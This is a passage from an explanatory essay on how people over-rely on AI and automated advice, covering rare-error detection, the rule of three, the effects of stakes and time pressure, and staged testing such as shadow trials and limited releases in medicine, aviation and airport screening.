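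Players and critics also raised the old complaint about error bars. Major League Baseball (MLB) puts the system's margin of error at around a sixth of an inch, yet lets it reverse calls on pitches measured less than a tenth of an inch from the edge of the zone. The encyclopedia article *Automated Ball-Strike System* cites a more exact figure from league officials, who told The Athletic that 95% of measurements are within 0.39 inches of the truth. If the errors follow a bell curve, the standard deviation is about 0.2 inches, and a pitch measured as a tenth of an inch inside the zone has about a 31% chance of having been outside it. The league allows a buffer for this uncertainty when it grades umpires, but not when it reverses their calls.

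*Automated Balls and Strikes* (2026), from Umpire Scorecards, a website that rates umpires, treats the challenge system as a new definition of a strike, a solution that Collins and Evans had foreseen. The site now measures umpires' accuracy against the machine's zone. This definition keeps the game moving and gives everyone an answer within seconds, but it also means that baseball's success rates measure how well players predict the cameras' calls. Those rates show how often players are right only to the extent that the cameras are accurate.

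## Do lessons from low-stakes settings hold when the stakes are high?

A nurse who plays a quiz with an AI teammate in the evening brings the same attention, memory and trust to the ward the next morning. If she tends to accept confident answers in the game, she probably sometimes does so at work too. Some direct evidence supports this. In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simple flight task with reliable gauges and a computer aid that sometimes failed to mention an event. Students with the aid missed 41% of those events, while students without it missed 3%. Mosier and others had already tested airline pilots in a simulator with similar failures, and the pilots missed about 55%. The tasks weren't identical, so the two figures don't show that pilots are worse than students, but they do show that experience hadn't made the pilots immune.

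People probably make the same kinds of mistake at work as in games. How often they make them is harder to predict, because workplace machines are wrong less often, more is at stake, and people learn of errors later.

### When errors are rare

In most of the experiments described earlier, at least a quarter of the machine's outputs were wrong. A hospital would soon stop using a machine that bad, so its staff would usually be looking for rarer errors. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a target, such as a tool, in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in 100 did.

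*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists replications of the effect with luggage, mammograms, skin lesions and road hazards. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners show it too, so this is one laboratory result that does carry over to professionals.

A game can also reveal the effect if enough people play it. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes one in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of those that turned up more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that turned up less than 0.15% of the time. (Players also had less practice at recognising the rarest items, which may explain part of the gap.)

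A radiologist checking for cancers that a program has missed may be looking for something far rarer than the targets in the 2005 experiment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the number of breast cancers at three or four per 1,000 women screened. If a program misses one cancer in ten, only about one scan in 2,900 contains a cancer it missed.

This comparison is indirect, because spotting a knife in a picture is not quite the same as spotting a wrong answer. But Bailey and Scerbo found in 2007 that people monitoring an automated system were worse at detecting its failures when it was more reliable. The experiments with frequent errors therefore probably overstate how many errors people catch at work.

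They may also overstate how many right answers people spoil. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people missed more targets but raised fewer false alarms as targets became rarer. Suppose a screener checks 1,000 bags, ten of which contain a weapon. With invented false-alarm rates, the trade might look like this:

| | Weapons missed | False alarms | Total errors |
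|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 7%, false alarms 5% | 0.7 | 49.5 | 50.2 |
| Misses 30%, false alarms 1% | 3 | 9.9 | 12.9 |

The second screener makes about a quarter as many mistakes but lets through four times as many weapons. That would be an improvement if all mistakes were equally serious, but at an airport, missing a weapon is worse than raising a false alarm.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argue that these misses are easy to reduce by letting people correct their answers, which suggests that many are slips from answering "no" too quickly. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute them to wandering attention instead. Letting people correct their answers would help with slips, but not if they never noticed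 the target because their minds had wandered.

Most remedies for missing rare targets have worked poorly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and others tried, including working in pairs and forcing people to slow down. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also caused more false alarms. Taking a majority vote can increase the number of missed targets. In one condition of the 2026 labelling study, with targets in 10% of images, individuals missed more than half of them and the pooled answers missed even more. If each person independently misses 55% of targets, a majority vote among seven people will miss about 61%.

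### What 300 clean trials prove

A trial may contain no errors because the machine is excellent or because the trial was too short. If a machine is wrong with probability *p* on each use, and its errors are independent, the chance of *n* uses without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that would still produce such a clean run 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after *n* independent trials without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*. (The 352 error-free drafts in Lijo's example come from the same calculation.)

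After 300 trials without an error, a tester can be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than 1%. That would be good enough for a quiz team, but a system that people use a million times would make 10,000 errors at that rate. The tester would need 300,000 clean trials to be equally confident that the system would average no more than ten errors per million uses. A single error in the first 300 trials would raise the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

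The rule also assumes that the trials resemble later use. Entering three hundred insulin doses on phones that use a decimal point would not expose a fault that affects only phones that use a decimal comma.

Personal experience is an even weaker guide. Suppose a program is wrong once in 10,000 uses, and each of 200 people uses it 5,000 times. Together they will get about 100 wrong answers in a million uses, but about 61% of the users will never get one and could truthfully report that the program has never been wrong for them.

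### Do money and deadlines make people more careful?

Researchers can't put lives at risk to study high stakes, but they can vary pay. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, reward weakened the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. With AI advice, though, higher stakes have sometimes increased people's reliance and sometimes reduced it.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked participants about visual details in films, chosen because the AI they used nearly always got them wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In one of the five experiments, with 843 people, half gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

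| | No money at stake | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer, no AI | 32% | 41% |
| Declined to answer, AI available | 2% | 8% |
| Right, no AI | 28% | 27% |
| Right, AI available | 11% | 16% |

With money at stake, people consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. They did better, but were still far less accurate than people without AI. At these rates, they would have lost about six cents a question on average, when they could have declined to answer and lost nothing. The test was harsh, since an AI that is nearly always wrong is unusual and participants had no reason to expect one.

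Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) used reasoning puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, which the AI gave about half the time. In an experiment with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and heard immediately whether they were right. Among people who consulted the AI, this group rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92% compared with 88%), so they were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

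In an experiment reported in *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025), people accepted more of an AI's wrong answers when the stakes were higher. Fifty-two people diagnosed an invented bone disease in computer-generated creatures, with an AI that was wrong on 12 of 40 images. For some, the disease was mild and the bonus was £1.50. For others, it was life-threatening and the bonus was £4.50, but they needed higher accuracy to keep it. The high-stakes group took longer and was no more accurate overall. The sample was small, and Johnson changed the story, the bonus and the accuracy target together, so it isn't clear which of them mattered.

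Higher pay may reduce over-reliance mainly when people have some way to check the answer. It did so in the large mazes described earlier, where people could trace a path. In Johnson's task, people may have doubted their own reading of the images, and doubted it more the longer they thought. That would explain the conflicting results, but nobody has tested it by varying both the stakes and the ease of checking in the same high-stakes job. Doctors also have more to lose than £4.50, and fear of blame could make them check more carefully, or follow the machine because that is easier to defend afterwards.

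The results on deadlines are mixed too. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked people to choose medicines for imaginary aliens by following logical rules. In their first experiment, a timer did not significantly increase over-reliance. But people who had worked with the timer kept working fast after it disappeared, which made the timed and untimed conditions harder to compare. In a second experiment, they gave 316 people either a timer throughout or no timer. This time the timer increased over-reliance among people who always saw the AI's advice before deciding. If the habit of hurrying lasts, people who train in a fast game may also hurry through work that doesn't require speed.

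Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether both were the same person. Participants then saw the answer of a system they knew was right 92.3% of the time. They changed their answer in 17.7% of cases after a two-second look and 14.8% after a ten-second look. The system's answers raised accuracy most when people saw the faces only briefly, so relying on them more was largely sensible. Shorter viewing times did not significantly increase the number of system errors people accepted, but the system made only two errors at each time limit, too few to rule out an increase.

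Two more experiments found no clear increase in how often people accepted errors under time pressure. With 30 seconds per puzzle, Shaw and Nave's participants followed 72% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 75% without a limit. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images. Wrong advice overturned a correct first estimate in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it moved the final estimates further from the truth. When the result is a number, such as a dose, counting accepted errors is not enough, because the size of each error also matters.

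### When nobody learns the answer for a year

Errors at work are rarer than in a game and can take years to come to light, as they did for the sub-postmasters.

If 3.5 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, a radiologist who reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year will read scans from about 17 or 18 women with cancer. A program that misses one cancer in ten will miss about two of these. In the trivia tournament, a team saw roughly 49 wrong AI answers to bonus questions in a single game. The radiologist would need about 28 years to encounter that many cancers missed by the program, and might not hear about some of them until long after reading the scan.

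At work, radiologists also find out about the program's false alarms much sooner than about its missed cancers. Further tests usually show within weeks that a marked spot is harmless, but a cancer that both the program and the radiologist miss may not be discovered until the woman has symptoms or returns for her next scan. A hospital can partly correct this by collecting later diagnoses and sending them to the people who read the scans, but no training game can supply those diagnoses.

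Even prompt feedback may not be enough, as the study by Choudhury and colleagues showed.

### Does trust earned on easy tasks carry over?

People often extend their trust in a machine to tasks it is not as good at. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. This is a reasonable guess about people, since an accountant who can handle a merger can presumably add up a column of figures. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes earlier studies in which participants could predict a person's performance on one task from their performance on another, but did poorly at predicting a language model's. Participants also assumed that what people find hard would be hard for the model.

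People judge an AI's errors by how easily a human would have avoided them. In an experiment reported in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI that looks for people on the track. They gave it about 95 out of 100 when it found everyone, about 70 when it missed people who were hard to see, and 56 when it missed people who were easy to see. The ratings may judge the AI's design fairly, but a train that hits someone does the same harm whether that person was easy or hard to see.

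Anthis and colleagues distinguish a tool that fails where people expect it to from one whose pattern of failure is clear. A calculator's abilities are nothing like a person's, since it can do enormous sums but can't hold a conversation, yet people rely on it without trouble because they know what it can do. On this view, a run of successes on easy cases does little to prepare someone for hard ones. Showing a trainee where the machine starts to fail, including on cases that look easy, would be more useful. Anthis and colleagues offer this as an idea for further research, and their own experiment did not vary how easy the pattern was to learn.

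### Between the game and full use

An organisation can close some of these gaps before it relies on a machine for everything.

| Step | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator with planted faults | Whether trained people notice a dangerous fault | How often that fault occurs in practice |
| Shadow trial | How accurate the machine is on current, real cases | What people do when they see its outputs |
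| Planted threat images | What share of known threats people catch during normal work | Whether they would catch threats that nobody thought to plant |
| Limited release | What happens when people act on the outputs | Failures too rare to appear in so few uses |

In a flight simulator, Mosier and her colleagues gave pilots a false engine-fire message while the other indicators stayed normal. All the pilots who received it shut the engine down, although they said in a questionnaire that such a message alone would not be enough evidence. About two-thirds later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there. The researchers could not have tested this safely in the air, but pilots in a simulator know that something is likely to go wrong, so they may be more alert than on an ordinary flight.

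In a shadow trial, a system runs on real cases without affecting what anyone does. In 2022, Kwong and colleagues described one at a children's hospital in Toronto that tested a program for predicting which infants have a blocked kidney. In development, the program gave a higher score to an affected infant than to an unaffected one about 90% of the time. In the shadow trial this fell to 50%, no better than chance. The infants' ages and the side of the affected kidney were distributed differently than in the training data, and the image format had changed. After corrections, the figure rose to between 85% and 91% in two further sets of cases. No doctor saw the bad predictions, so nobody's treatment changed because of them, but the trial also could not show whether doctors would follow wrong predictions or override right ones.

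Airports test screeners during normal work by having software insert a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag. The screener finds out afterwards that it was a test. These tests make threats appear more often and give screeners quick feedback, the combination that improved detection in the laboratory. In 2016, Meuter and Lacherez analysed four months of test results from an Australian airport and found that screeners caught fewer threats when they had been at the screen for more than ten minutes and bags came quickly.

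It is less clear that planted images make people better at the job. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that, in simulated screening, adding planted cancers did not find more real ones than having two people read each scan. Planted images also test only the person at the screen. In 2015, undercover testers in the United States got mock weapons or explosives past airport security in 95% of attempts. Those tests also covered the scanners and body searches, so the figure can't be compared with the share of planted images that a screener misses.

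A limited release tests the machine with the people who will use it, in the places where they will use it. In 2020 Beede and colleagues described how 11 clinics in Thailand used a Google program that screens photographs for diabetic eye disease. In the first six months, the program rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to assess, partly because many clinics had no room dark enough to take good ones. A shadow trial in the same rooms could also have revealed that problem, but it could not have revealed that some nurses would discourage patients from taking part because they feared the program would send people on needless trips to a distant hospital.

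Even if a release of that size had produced no errors, the true error rate could, by the rule of three, still be as high as about 0.16%, or some 1,600 errors in a million images. The organisation would therefore have to keep checking a sample of outputs after full release, and be able to withdraw the program from every clinic quickly if it found a serious fault.
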